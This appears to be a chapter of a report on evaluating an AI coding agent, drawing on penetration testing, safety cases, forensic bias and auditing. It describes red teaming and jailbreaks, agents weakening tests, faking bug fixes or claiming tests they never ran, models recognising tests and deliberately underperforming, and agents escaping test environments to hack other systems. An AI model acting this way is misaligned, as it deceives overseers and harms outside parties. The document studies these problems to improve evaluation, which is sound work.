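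## Probing the system: what penetration testers bring and where AI differs

A trial with fixed scenarios can show how often the coding agent weakens a test, but it won't find a failure that nobody wrote a scenario for. Evaluation teams therefore also have people attack the system more freely, within agreed limits, as penetration testers do for a living.

For *Understanding Hackers' Work*, Happe and Cito (2023) interviewed twelve security practitioners about their assignments. In a penetration test, one or two people typically spend five to ten days trying to break a single target thoroughly. In a red-team exercise, which is always covert, three or four people spend 30 days or more imitating real intruders. AI companies tend to call any adversarial testing "red teaming", so whoever hires testers for the coding agent should ask which kind of work they have done.

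### The same steps, different results

Votipka, Stevens and colleagues (2018), in *Hackers vs. Testers*, interviewed 25 people who look for security flaws. Some were software testers, who examine a product before its release. The others were white-hat hackers, who look for flaws after release and report them, often for a reward. Both groups described much the same steps:

1. Gather information about the program, including flaws that others have found in it.
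2. Learn how it works.
3. Map the attack surface, which is every place where an outsider can feed something into the program.
4. Try inputs that the developers may not have expected.
5. Recognise which of the odd results are vulnerabilities.
6. Report them to someone who can fix them.

The hackers and testers got different results, mainly because the hackers had seen more kinds of vulnerability. They had learned from paid work, hacking competitions, other hackers and published reports of flaws. The testers had narrower experience, much of it with their own employers' products.

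The steps suit the coding agent. Its attack surface includes every bug report, comment and document it reads, and a penetration tester would soon ask what an intruder could reach by taking the agent over. Step 5 is harder for a newcomer to AI. Anyone from security will recognise a leaked password as a serious failure, but someone who has read few transcripts may see only a glitch when an agent reports passing a test it never ran. The psychologists who designed taste experiments without knowing about taste had the same trouble. Votipka and colleagues recorded how people said they worked but did not measure what those people found, so the study is better evidence of why the groups differ than of how much.

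### Putting beginners to work

Experienced hackers are scarce, as Votipka (2020) notes in *A Human-Centric Approach to Software Vulnerability Discovery*, so most teams will include beginners. In *The Industrial Age of Hacking*, Nosco, Ziegler and colleagues (2020) tested a way of organising such a team.

Twelve people from the US military's Cyber Command formed two teams of six with a similar mix of experience. They looked for bugs in OpenWrt, an operating system for internet routers, mostly with fuzzers. These programs feed many generated inputs to software until something crashes. Before a fuzzer can start, someone has to write a "harness" that connects it to the software.

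Under the depth-first strategy, a whole team studied the same two important programs for a week. Under the breadth-first strategy, team members chose from about a thousand others. Beginners tried the simplest thing that might work, and when they got stuck, they wrote down what they had learned and moved on. More experienced colleagues took on the difficult programs, starting from those notes. The teams then swapped strategies. Afterwards, the researchers ran every harness three times, for 24 hours each, and counted the distinct bugs.

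| Team and week | Strategy | Harnesses | Bugs in each of the three runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, first week | Depth-first | 8 | 3, 2, 3 |
| A, second week | Breadth-first | 42 | 31, 23, 40 |
| B, first week | Breadth-first | 61 | 42, 49, 40 |
| B, second week | Depth-first | 12 | 4, 4, 4 |

With both teams combined, the difference was statistically significant (p = 0.002). The breadth-first strategy also turned up more of the kinds of bugs that attackers can exploit. All twelve participants thought it was easier for a novice to contribute to, though it made them feel less like a team.

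A thousand programs contain more easy bugs than two do. Nosco and colleagues accept this but reply that real systems are like that too. They also devised the breadth-first strategy themselves, and two of them led the teams. Two weeks of using the strategy did not turn beginners into experts. Participants felt better prepared, but their scores on three practical tests did not improve significantly (p = 0.02024, against a threshold of 0.020).

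A company can't swap its coding agent for an easier target, but it can divide up the attack surface. Beginners could run standard automated attacks against each pair of the agent's tools and report anything odd to a specialist, who would then have a list of leads to start from.

### Where security testing and AI red teaming part ways

*How to Improve AI Red-Teaming*, from the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a think tank at Georgetown University, describes red teaming as fairly mature in cybersecurity but less clearly defined in AI. The differences matter to a penetration tester in five areas.

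| | Security red teaming | AI red teaming |
|---|---|---|
| Scope and authorisation | Written rules list the targets, the forbidden actions and the tester's legal protection | Anything from detailed rules to "make it misbehave" |
| Attacker | A particular kind of intruder, with stated aims and resources | Often unstated; could be a user, an outsider or the model itself |
| Reproducibility | An attack usually works again on the same version | The same input may work on some runs and not others |
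| What counts as a finding | Usually access that the tester should not have | Often a judgement about how harmful an answer is |
| Checking a fix | Repeat the attack on the corrected code | Repeat it in many forms, and still not be sure |

Sinha, Grimes and colleagues (2025), in *From Firewalls to Frontiers*, argue that AI red teaming should become a branch of security red teaming. They cite a review in which none of the 99 papers on AI red teams reported a "pre-engagement" stage, when testers and client agree on scope and rules, and none of the 69 papers on security red teams reported an attack on an AI component. Pre-engagement is missing partly because of who writes the papers, since an academic attacking a public model has no client to negotiate with. But a penetration tester who joins the coding agent's evaluation can help from the first day by asking whether the team may touch the live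 repository, who can stop the test, and what happens if a real password leaks.

The tester also asks who the attacker is. *A Systematic Review of Algorithmic Red Teaming Methodologies for Assurance and Security* (2026) finds that most AI red teaming concentrates on jailbreaks, which are inputs that get a model to ignore its safety rules, and does little threat modelling. Some of that effort goes into extracting information that an attacker could find with a web search. An attacker who finds an unprotected server also doesn't need a jailbreak. *Lessons From Red Teaming 100 Generative AI Products* (2025) describes the broader approach of Microsoft's red team, which imitates real attacks on whole products, including the ordinary software around the model.

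A less familiar kind of attacker is the coding agent itself, which might use the permissions its owners gave it to do something they would forbid. Sinha and colleagues compare this to an insider threat, such as a dishonest employee. A penetration tester with experience of insider cases will at least ask what the agent could do with its normal access.

Repeating someone else's AI red-teaming exercise is difficult because its results depend on small choices. In *On the Framing Effect of AI Red-Teaming Instructions*, Feffer, Qian and colleagues (2026) took the instructions from five real exercises and rewrote each for three types of harm, described at three levels of detail. They had the same AI attacker produce 100 attacks from each of the 45 resulting sets of instructions, then tried every attack on five models, for a total of 22,500 attempts. Very broad and very specific descriptions of the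 harm led to more successful attacks than those in between. Attacks also succeeded more often when the instructions included examples, and less often when they included definitions of harm.

The five exercises used human attackers, who may respond differently to the same wording. Even so, a client told that "red teaming found few problems" should ask to see the instructions. *Comparison requires valid measurement* (2026) goes further and proposes defining in advance which attacks matter and how likely they are, so that the success rate estimates a defined quantity.

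Judging findings can take as much work as producing them. CSET's *Revisiting AI Red-Teaming* describes a public exercise at which judges worked all weekend to assess every report by hand, because people disagree about what counts as a harm. Coding agents' failures are easier to judge. People will agree that an agent failed if it published a private file, though they may still argue about whether it was authorised to delete one.

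A penetration tester's habits are most likely to mislead when it comes to fixes. Developers can often repair a conventional flaw with a small change to the code, and the tester repeats the attack to confirm that it no longer works. Many AI weaknesses have no known repair. For more than a decade, researchers have studied images that fool image classifiers, but they have made little progress on preventing these errors. If a vendor trains the coding agent to ignore one hidden instruction, the agent may still obey a reworded version. Sinha and colleagues advise treating such weaknesses as classes, rather than one at a time, and putting other defences around the model. Conventional security has a few similar cases, such as Spectre, a family of flaws in computer processors that nobody can fully patch.

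This gives the company a reason to prefer fixes outside the model. If it removes the agent's ability to send data to outside addresses, a tester can check that the connection is closed. But if the company relies on better training, 300 failed attacks show only that the kind of attack tried rarely succeeds, and a real attacker will look for another kind.

Some researchers would keep AI testing separate from security, with its own channels for reporting flaws, because they think security's structures would hold it back. Sinha and colleagues reply that attackers don't care whether a weakness is in the model or the software. That is a good argument for having both skills on the team, but it doesn't settle which people should have them.

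### Who turns out to be good at it

There is little direct evidence on how well penetration testing skills transfer to AI evaluation. Nobody appears to have given the same AI system to penetration testers, AI engineers and beginners and compared what they found.

Competitions are better evidence of which tasks are difficult than of which testers are skilled. *Breaking Guardrails, Facing Walls* (Bozdemir, Bertollo and Burgess, 2025) reports on a ten-day contest with 217 active players and 11 challenges. About 98% completed the introductory task, but only 34% solved the last one, which had several layers of defence. So almost anyone who enters such a contest can get past a simple safeguard, and a team that hires specialists to do only that is wasting money. According to *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), Anthropic asked applicants to a red-teaming programme about their experience. Most of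 those it invited had attacked language models before, and some hunted bugs full-time, but this reflects who applied and whom Anthropic chose.

Job titles don't help much either, because people who do different work might all put "AI red teaming" on a CV. In *Organization Matters* (2025), staff at firms that do red teaming under contract described simulating attackers to find technical risks. Another participant, at a large social media platform, oversaw a system that writes comments under users' posts, and checked it against a fixed list of keywords.

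The closest comparison of skills comes from people using AI to solve security problems, which is different from attacking an AI system. *Understanding Human-AI Collaboration in Cybersecurity Competitions* (Tang, Janis and colleagues, 2026) studied 41 people in a 24-hour hacking contest where an AI assistant was available. Those who reported strong skills in both security and AI generally scored highest. Among those with plenty of AI experience but little security knowledge, 64% achieved intermediate or high scores. Among those with neither, 85% solved at most one challenge, as did two of the three people who knew security but not AI.

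The safest reading of Tang and colleagues' results is that each skill helps, and that people with security knowledge alone may struggle at first. The results are a poor basis for ranking AI skill above security skill, because the study measured AI expertise by how many security challenges people had already solved with AI, which partly reflects security experience. The figures are also inconsistent, since the table of participants implies that only three people had low security and high AI expertise, and 64% of three is not a whole number.

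An evaluation organisation could get better evidence cheaply by giving two penetration testers, two AI engineers and two pairs made up of one of each equal time with the same copy of the coding agent. It would then count the distinct failures that someone else can reproduce.

### Helping a model do its best

An evaluator who needs to know whether a model could help a criminal break into a bank has to help the model succeed, by giving it suitable tools, rewriting its instructions, letting it retry and perhaps training it further. This work, called elicitation, has no close counterpart in security, because a penetration tester wants the target to fail and never has to improve it first.

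Early tests repeatedly understated what models could do. Petrov and Volkov (2025), in *Evaluating AI cyber capabilities with crowdsourced elicitation*, note that Meta reported a 5% success rate for models on one type of hacking task and 24% on another. Google researchers raised these to 100% and 76% with straightforward changes to the software around the model. On another set of hacking problems, a reported 40% rose to 92% after five weeks of work. The models are now obsolete, but their low initial scores came from how they were tested.

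Petrov and Volkov then had the problem themselves. In March 2025 their organisation, Palisade Research, entered an agent in a contest, where it solved 19 of 20 challenges. A week later they entered it in a more varied contest, and it solved 5 of 62. A rival that had also solved 19 in the first contest solved 20 in the second. About two-thirds of the new challenges required the agent to interact with other machines, and Palisade's set-up wasn't designed for that. Anyone who saw only the second score would have concluded that the agent was bad at hacking.

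Effort is an unreliable guide to whether elicitation has gone far enough. In the first contest, one team spent about 500 hours designing its agent and another spent 17, yet both solved 19 challenges. Familiarity with AI seems to help. In Tang and colleagues' study, people with more AI expertise succeeded in 62% of the tasks they gave the assistant, compared with 27% for people with less. Novices also accounted for 91% of the cases in which the model's safeguards interfered with the work. Yet the best fully autonomous agent would have come second in the whole contest, so part of the skill is evidently knowing when to let the model work without help.

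According to *Frontier Lag* (2026), METR found that on certain agent tasks, differences in elicitation, or how the model is set up, changed the results much more than differences between model versions did. An evaluator therefore needs a rule for when to stop improving the set-up. One developer's safety framework, quoted in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), bases the amount of effort on the resources of the attackers in the threat model. If the threat is a criminal gang with two good programmers and three months, an afternoon of trying prompts is not enough. Engineers who build agents every day are probably best suited to this work, with a penetration tester to advise them on what a human attacker would try next.

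### When the model recognises the test

Good elicitation assumes that the model is trying. Beth Barnes of METR told the careers organisation 80,000 Hours in an interview that a model that reasons at length before answering could recognise a test of dangerous abilities and deliberately do a mediocre job. She didn't think models were likely to be doing this at the time. But a weak model and a capable one that held back would get the same result, so an evaluator can't tell from a low score alone which kind of model it is.

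Models can often recognise tests. In *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated*, Needham, Edkins and colleagues (2025) showed models 1,000 prompts and transcripts, some from evaluations and some from real use. The best model scored 0.83 at telling them apart and people scored 0.92, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Models and people both found it easier when the transcript showed an agent at work, so it may be especially hard to test a coding agent without it recognising the test.

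Recognising a test can also change a model's behaviour. Anthropic's 2025 system card for Claude Sonnet 4.5 reports that the model remarked on possibly being in a test in about 13% of transcripts from an automated audit. That figure is a minimum, because a model may suspect a test without saying so. When researchers suppressed the internal signals associated with such suspicions, some kinds of misbehaviour became more common. Newer models are probably better at spotting tests, so these figures are better treated as a sign that the problem is real than as estimates for late 2026.

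Cheating is a separate problem because an agent that fakes a bug fix to get a good score may do the same at work, whether or not it thinks anyone is testing it. Gray Swan, a security startup, publishes cheating rates across 25 scenarios in its *Frontier Hazard Tracker* (December 2026). GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8% of runs, Claude Fable 5.2 in 4.1%, Gemini 4 Neon in 8.0%, Grok 4.7 in 50.9% and Gemini 3.8 Flash in 62.8%.

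Differences that large are unlikely to be noise, and a company choosing an agent should take them seriously. The low figures need more caution because twenty-five scenarios are a small sample of the situations in which an agent could cheat, however many times Gray Swan ran each one. A rate of 0.8% could also mean either that a model rarely cheats or only that it rarely cheats when the task looks like a test.

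### What malingerers, diesel cars and athletes can teach

Other professions have long had to test subjects with a reason to behave differently under examination.

Psychologists who assess injury claims sometimes suspect that a person is exaggerating a memory problem. In one common test for this, the psychologist shows the person 50 simple pictures, then presents each beside a new one, and the person picks the one they have seen before. Someone with no memory of the pictures would get about 25 right by guessing. The chance of getting 15 or fewer is about 0.3%, so a score that low suggests the person knew the answers and avoided them.

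The same arithmetic works for a model taking a two-choice test, but it catches only clumsy faking. A model that aimed for mediocrity, as Barnes feared, would score above chance. A model might also score below chance because it misread the format or the questions were misleading. Psychologists also treat failure at tasks that even badly impaired patients can do as a sign of faking. That sign is much weaker for AI, since models that excel at logic can still miscount the coffee mugs in a picture.

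Emissions testing is a closer parallel because the system under test was software. In 2015 the US Environmental Protection Agency announced that Volkswagen had programmed diesel cars to detect the standard laboratory test from clues such as steering wheel position. The cars ran their full pollution controls during the test but emitted up to 40 times the permitted nitrogen oxides on the road. Researchers at West Virginia University had exposed the gap by driving the cars with portable measuring equipment. The European Union has since added road tests to its laboratory tests.

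Measuring behaviour in real use carries over well. The company can log the coding agent's real work and compare its tampering rate with the rate from the trial, without showing the agent anything unusual. A large difference would be a warning even if nobody could explain it. Finding the cause would be harder than it was at Volkswagen, though. Engineers wrote the car's test-detecting code on purpose, so investigators could look for the code and the people who wrote it. A model may learn to recognise tests without anyone intending it, and investigators would have no such code to find.

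Anti-doping officials assume that some athletes will always use methods laboratories can't yet detect. They test without notice, and leading athletes must name an hour each day when testers can find them. They also store samples for up to ten years. When the International Olympic Committee reanalysed samples from the 2008 and 2012 Games with better methods, it caught more than 100 athletes who had originally passed.

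Storage may be the most useful of these practices for AI evaluators, and the cheapest. A team that keeps complete transcripts can search them again when somebody discovers a new way of cheating. It should also negotiate continued access to the exact model version it tested, because developers withdraw old ones. Surprise visits help less, because the coding agent gets no advance warning anyway, and when it identifies a test, it usually does so from the content.

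Evaluators can remove a suspected clue and rerun the agent, which none of these professions can do with their subjects. A psychologist, for example, can't erase a claimant's memory of the waiting room before repeating an assessment.

### Keeping the test contained

Testing a capable agent can harm people who have nothing to do with the test, as happened when OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face. Reuters reported in December 2026 that Anthropic and OpenAI had disclosed cases of agents leaving test environments and hacking other systems.

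Penetration testers already know that tests can do damage. Happe and Cito's interviewees said that clients commonly provide a separate copy of a system for destructive tests. Power plants seldom have one, so testing usually waits for a planned shutdown. In these tests a person chooses each step and can decide against it, whereas an AI agent may take its next step before anyone has read the last one.

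Laboratories that handle dangerous microbes have more experience of containing something that acts on its own. They choose the level of containment before work starts, based on how much harm the organism could do. They use several barriers so that one failure doesn't release the organism, and have specialists check the safety cabinets at least once a year.

In 2007, foot-and-mouth disease reached farms near Pirbright, in southern England, where two organisations worked with the virus on one site. Investigators concluded that it had probably escaped through old, leaking drains that both organisations used. For a coding agent, the equivalent might be a shared server for downloading software or storing logs, which each team assumes another has secured. Before the agent starts, a penetration tester should spend a few days trying to get out of the test environment, paying particular attention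 to anything the environment shares with other systems.

Biosafety has two weaknesses as a guide to AI containment. First, an AI agent pursuing a goal may try every way out, which a virus doesn't do. Second, laboratories usually know which organism they have, while AI evaluators run tests to find out what a model can do. Evaluators therefore have to choose containment that would hold the model if it were as capable as it could plausibly be.

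OpenAI has moved in that direction. It paused training and evaluation of its most capable models for eleven days in September 2026, after a research model gained limited access to the internet. It says in *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) that frontier training now runs without live internet access, that its strongest models continually test the containment, and that a central system can stop a job's output within 35 seconds of an order. Someone still has to notice the problem and have the authority to give the order. The team should first rehearse both steps with a harmless agent.

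Tighter containment also makes a test easier to recognise. A coding agent that can't download an ordinary software library, and finds only obviously fake passwords in the repository, has good reason to suspect it is being tested. The team can remove some of these clues without weakening containment by supplying local copies of the libraries and realistic but worthless passwords. Because other clues will remain, the team will also have to rely on records of the agent's real work.

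## Judging the evidence and reporting it: what safety assessors, forensic examiners and auditors bring

The evaluation team now has a hazard analysis, trial results, notes from the attacks and many transcripts. The managers who must decide about the coding agent will read almost none of it. They need a judgement they can rely on without repeating the work. Providing such judgements is the job of some older professions. Safety assessors judge whether an aircraft or a reactor is safe enough to operate. Forensic examiners tell courts what a fingerprint shows, and financial auditors tell investors whether a company's accounts are fair.

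### A safety case for the coding agent

A safety case is an argument that a system is safe enough for a stated use. It consists of a main claim, the smaller claims that together support it, and the evidence for each. The people who build or run the system usually write it, and an assessor who had no part in the work then looks for its weak points.

Requiring a convincing safety case before a company can proceed puts the burden of proof on the developer, so missing evidence becomes a reason to wait. *Why AI evaluation regimes are bad*, a forum post, objects that evaluation normally leaves outsiders to show that a model is dangerous while development continues.

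Developers have often published evidence without explaining how it supports their conclusions. According to *AI companies' eval reports mostly don't support their claims*, a post about o3-generation models, OpenAI reported four tests of biological knowledge and troubleshooting. The company concluded that its models were close to helping novices create known biological threats, but didn't explain how the scores supported that conclusion or what scores would have changed it.

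Suppose the company expects the coding agent to fix 1,000 bugs in its first year, all in one product. The main claim of its safety case is that weakened tests will let no more than two faulty fixes reach customers in that year. Three smaller claims support it:

| Claim | Evidence | What an assessor would ask |
|---|---|---|
| The agent weakens tests in about 2% of bug fixes | 6 of 300 trial runs | Are the trial's bugs typical, and did the agent recognise the test? |
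| Reviewers miss about 5% of weakened tests | They approved 2 of 40 planted changes | Does the agent disguise its changes better than the team did? |
| The agent will stay the same all year | The vendor promises to announce new versions | Who repeats the trial when a new version arrives? |

The argument connecting them is that 1,000 × 0.02 × 0.05 = 1 faulty fix a year, which is within the limit of two.

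An assessor would probably start with the small samples. The 95% confidence interval for 6 out of 300 extends to 4.3%, and the interval for 2 out of 40 extends to nearly 17%. If both true rates were that high, about seven faulty fixes would reach customers (1,000 × 0.043 × 0.169). That combination is pessimistic, but the evidence can't show that the number would stay within the limit of two. More of the uncertainty comes from the 40 planted changes than from the 300 runs, so the team should extend the trial of the reviewers first.

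The assessor could then ask the team to show fresh reviewers the six weakened tests that the agent itself produced. If the reviewers miss three, the 5% figure is almost certainly wrong for this agent, because reviewers with a true miss rate of 5% would miss three or more out of six only about 0.2% of the time.

If a safety case relies on a low score to claim that a model cannot do something, the assessor should also check whether the score had levelled off when the testers stopped. OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026) cites British government tests of hacking ability in which a tenfold larger computing budget improved performance by up to 59%. Performance was still rising at the largest budget, so the scores were lower limits on ability.

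An assessor can also accept the main claim but dispute part of the case for it. In August 2026 Anthropic published a risk report that covered the danger of AI automating its own research. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's models as of mid-July was low, but found it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

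### The Nimrod's safety case

On 2 September 2006 a Royal Air Force Nimrod caught fire over Afghanistan soon after refuelling in the air, and all 14 people on board died. Fuel had most likely leaked onto a hot pipe. The manufacturer, BAE Systems, had prepared a safety case for the aircraft, and the Ministry of Defence had accepted it.

The Nimrod Review, which the lawyer Charles Haddon-Cave published in 2009, concluded that a careful safety case would have exposed the danger. Nearly everyone involved assumed that the Nimrod was safe because it had flown for more than thirty years, so they treated the work as documenting what they already believed. BAE Systems left about 40% of the hazards "open" and 30% "unclassified", but gave its customer the impression that it had finished. QinetiQ, the independent adviser, endorsed the result without checking it properly. Haddon-Cave recommended shorter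 safety cases and suggested renaming them "risk cases" to remind authors to look for danger.

The same thing could happen with the coding agent, especially if the engineering department has already decided to install it and wants paperwork that supports the decision. One precaution is to write down, before the trial, which results would invalidate the case. If nobody can name any, the trial is not really a test. Another is to have the assessor choose a few hazards and trace each one back to the raw transcripts, because a tidy summary can hide unfinished work like that left by BAE Systems.

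### Safety cases for frontier AI

Researchers have begun to adapt safety cases to frontier models. In *A sketch of an AI control safety case* (2025), Tomek Korbak and colleagues outline one for an AI agent that works inside an AI company and might try to smuggle out confidential data. A red team builds models that try to do this in a copy of the agent's working environment. The case depends on the red team having drawn out those models' full ability to steal data, on the safeguards working at least as well in real use as in the test, and on a cautious estimate of how often theft would succeed. In the same year, Joshua Clymer and colleagues took a similar approach to misuse by people. They used red teaming to estimate how much effort it takes to get past a model's safeguards, then modelled how much misuse that effort would prevent.

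By November 2026 OpenAI was using safety cases for models in training and internal use, and outside assessors were about to examine the same ground. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, quotes four claims that Apollo Research, a safety organisation, will assess at OpenAI. They concern "subversion", meaning attempts by a model to work covertly against its developer's intentions:

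1. Training did not encourage subversion.
2. Strong tests and red teaming do not bring it out.
3. Models have not attempted it during internal use.
4. The reasoning behind an attempt would be detectable.

This case depends largely on detection, because a clean record in internal use means little if nobody would have noticed an attempt. Clean test results are similarly weak evidence if the model may have suspected it was being tested. OpenAI's playbook describes a test in which Apollo Research led GPT-5.5 to believe that high scores might block its release. The model still answered correctly, but in 52% of those samples its reasoning showed moderate or stronger signs that it suspected its alignment was being tested, compared with none of the comparison samples.

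### Forensic examiners and what they already know

In 2004 the FBI wrongly matched a fingerprint from the Madrid train bombings to Brandon Mayfield, a lawyer in Oregon. In an experiment published in 2006, the cognitive scientist Itiel Dror and two colleagues showed each of five experienced examiners a pair of prints that the examiner had declared a match in a real case about five years earlier. They told the examiners that it was the mistaken pair from the Madrid case. Three now said that the prints did not match, one could not decide, and only one stood by the original conclusion.

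This is contextual bias, in which irrelevant information about a case changes how an expert reads the evidence. It can have the most effect when the evidence is ambiguous. Five examiners is a very small sample, and examiners sometimes contradict themselves even without a misleading story. But Dror and Greg Hampikian found a similar result in 2011 with a mixed DNA sample from a sexual assault. The original analysts, who knew about the case, had concluded that a suspect could have contributed to the mixture. Of 17 analysts who saw the same data without knowing about the case, 12 ruled the suspect out, four found the evidence inconclusive and one agreed with the original conclusion.

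Dror and others recommend revealing information to examiners in stages. An examiner studies the print from the crime scene and records its features before seeing the suspect's print. Details that might sway the examiner come later or not at all, and the examiner must explain any change of mind. A case manager decides who needs to know what, and a second examiner checks the conclusion without knowing what the first one decided. Some context is still necessary, since a pathologist, for example, may need to know where a body was found to work out how the person died.

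Kalkar and colleagues want evaluation organisations to expect bias and manage it, since good intentions and credentials don't prevent it. People who read transcripts are most at risk, because a deleted test can look like sabotage or tidying up. A reader may lean towards sabotage if they know that the agent's vendor has a bad reputation, or towards tidying up if their employer hopes to renew the vendor's contract.

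Knowing the headline result can also skew a review. According to OpenAI, METR first estimated a time horizon of about 13 hours for GPT-5.4, then cut it to about 6 hours after human reviewers found that some successes were cheating. The correction was necessary, but a team that checks surprisingly high scores for cheating also needs to check the failures for broken tasks, which make a model look weaker than it is. Otherwise, all its corrections will lower the score.

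The team could have people read the coding agent's transcripts in stages:

| Stage | What the reader sees | What the reader records |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The task, the agent's permissions and its actions | Whether it tampered, and how sure the reader is |
| 2 | The agent's reasoning and its own summary | Any change of verdict, with the reason |
| 3 | The model's name, the results so far and the other reader's verdict | Any further change, with the reason |

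Readers see the permissions first because they need them to judge whether an action was tampering. They see the agent's summary later because a fluent excuse may persuade a reader who has not yet formed a view. Readers may still guess the model from its style. To test whether the stages are worth the trouble, the team could tell half of its readers the vendor's name at the start and see whether their verdicts differ from the other half's. If an AI model does the reading, the team can give it the same transcript twice, changing only the vendor's name.

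### How auditors handle evidence

Auditing standards require "sufficient appropriate" evidence, which means enough evidence that is relevant and reliable. Auditors generally trust evidence from outside the client more than the client's own records, and what they have checked themselves more than what someone has told them. By these standards, a vendor's assurance that a coding agent cannot reach the payroll system is weak evidence. A copy of the access settings is better, and trying to reach the system from the agent's account is better still.

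An error in a company's accounts is material if it could reasonably change the decisions of people who rely on them. Auditors often begin with a figure such as 5% of pre-tax profit, but American regulators have warned since 1999 that a smaller error can also be material, for example if it makes a loss look like a profit or hides an illegal payment. An evaluation team can borrow this approach by agreeing with the company beforehand on which failures would change the decision. One published customer password might change it, even though a hundred badly worded comments in the code may not. Unlike financial errors, these failures have no common unit, so the team can't simply add them up.

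Auditors must document their work in enough detail for an experienced auditor with no connection to the job to understand what they did, what they found and why they reached their conclusions. American auditors must keep these papers for seven years. For the coding agent, the file would hold the transcripts, the agent's exact version and settings, the scoring code, and a note of every run the team excluded and why.

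An auditor who can't get enough evidence may issue a "disclaimer of opinion", a formal refusal to say whether the accounts are fair. Kalkar and colleagues propose that "insufficient evidence" should likewise be a valid finding about an AI system, so that a company gains nothing by withholding information. METR came close to this when it reported three scores for GPT-5.6 Sol and said none was a robust measurement. An auditor's training should help an evaluator resist the pressure to choose one score.

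### What makes an auditor good

In *Determinants of Auditor Expertise* (1990), Sarah Bonner and Barry Lewis tried to explain why some auditors perform better than others. They gave auditors with different amounts of experience several tasks, including one about manipulated earnings. They also measured the auditors' general problem-solving ability, their general knowledge of auditing and business, and the specialised knowledge that particular tasks required.

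The more experienced auditors did better on average, but task-relevant knowledge and general ability together explained the differences in performance better than years of experience did. An auditor can work for years without meeting a particular kind of problem that a junior colleague may have dealt with several times.

The study was correlational, and more able people may acquire more knowledge, so it can't show how much performance would improve if a firm taught someone the specialised material. It also covered only auditing tasks. Still, if length of service predicts auditors' performance poorly, it is unlikely to predict their performance in other work any better. A candidate who has spent three years testing access controls in software companies may be more useful to the coding agent's evaluation than a partner with twenty years of bank audits.

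### Whether accountants can evaluate AI

*A new frontier* (Journal of Accountancy, November 2025) makes the case for certified public accountants as AI evaluators. They are licensed, they follow established standards on independence and professional scepticism, and they already examine technology companies. In a System and Organization Controls (SOC) engagement, accountants examine the controls a service company uses to protect customers' data and keep its systems running. The article's interviewees expect AI assessments to be much like these engagements. The author works for the accountants' professional body, and several of the interviewees would profit from this new line of business.

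The main objection is that someone without technical depth can check only whether a company followed its procedures. Suppose the company's rules require a reviewer to approve every change by the coding agent. An accountant picks 60 changes, finds 60 approvals and reports that the control is working. Some of those changes may contain weakened tests that the reviewers missed. Somebody would have to read the code, or plant bad changes and see whether reviewers catch them, to find out.

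Journal of Accountancy partly accepts this. Accountants' licences already require them to have the relevant expertise on the team, and an executive at the accounting firm EY recommends pairing an auditor with a technology specialist. That recommendation doesn't settle which of them chooses what to test. Another interviewee describes a "scope negotiation" in which the vendor first considers its own risks, which helps determine the criteria for the examination. A vendor that overlooks a risk, or chooses not to mention it, could then get a clean report that doesn't cover that risk.

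Narrow audits can have little effect even when the law requires them. The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right* cites New York City's 2021 law on audits of AI hiring tools, which appears to have been too narrow to change employers' behaviour much.

*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) recommends that auditors choose their own measures instead of confirming the ones a company has picked. It suggests subcontracting or forming consortia where no single organisation has enough expertise. A large accounting firm could then supply the standard procedures and the staff, while a small laboratory designs and interprets the tests. The laboratory would need the right to publish a dissent, because otherwise the larger partner could soften its findings in the final report.

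They also propose four levels of assurance, so that readers know how much an audit can establish. At the lowest level, auditors depend heavily on information from the company and mostly assess particular systems. At the second, they have more access and examine the whole company. At the highest level, auditors could rule out serious deception by the company, but the top two levels are not yet feasible. Several of the paper's authors work for organisations that would carry out such audits, though acknowledging this limit goes against their commercial interest.

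### Who pays

American auditors may not own shares in a client, act as its managers or audit their own work. The partner in charge must hand the audit to another partner after five years, and members of the audit team must wait a year before taking a senior financial post at the client. But the client still pays the auditor. In 2000 the accounting firm Arthur Andersen earned about $25 million for auditing Enron and $27 million for other work for the company. Enron collapsed the next year, after hiding large debts.

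In a study published in 2013, Esther Duflo and colleagues tested another way of paying auditors in the Indian state of Gujarat. Factories there had to hire auditors to measure their pollution, and these auditors often reported readings just below the legal limit when the true figure was higher. For a randomly chosen group of factories, the researchers assigned the auditors at random, paid them a fixed fee from a central pool and had others recheck some of the readings. These auditors were 80% less likely to report falsely that a factory met the standard, and the factories reduced their pollution. Because the researchers changed several things at once, the payment method may explain only part of the improvement.

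Anthropic agrees that a company shouldn't pay its own evaluator directly, but it is doing so. In September 2026 it chose the consultancy Accenture to place evaluators inside the company. According to Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026), both companies expect to invest at least $1 billion in such work over five years. Faculty, Accenture's specialist AI business, leads the work. This arrangement is one way to combine a big firm's resources with technical depth. Stanciuc's *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* (2026) reports that Anthropic would prefer pooled or government funding but says that neither exists yet.

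Accenture is also Anthropic's business partner and uses its coding tool, Claude Code, more widely than any other customer. The two companies expanded their partnership the previous December, forming a joint business group and planning to train about 30,000 Accenture staff on Anthropic's models (Anthropic, 2025). American rules would generally bar an accounting firm from auditing the accounts of such a close partner. Accenture is big enough to survive without Anthropic's fees, but a damning evaluation would hurt products that its consultants recommend to clients.

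### Evaluators inside Anthropic and OpenAI

The case for evaluators working inside a company is that tests of a finished model come too late. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) points out that the Hugging Face incident arose well before OpenAI had a final model. Many risks also depend on how a company monitors its models and reacts to warnings, which outsiders can't learn from a model's answers.

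In September, Anthropic and OpenAI promised "employee-like" access. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced in October that a METR team had begun work on those terms. It added that evaluators should not own shares in the company they evaluate or depend on it financially. According to Boero's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* (2026), the team has six members and Anthropic can't veto their conclusions.

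Anthropic can still remove evidence. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) says METR was free to state its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said this information was confidential and could help other developers move faster. METR was allowed to disclose that there were redactions and whether its findings depended on the redacted evidence.

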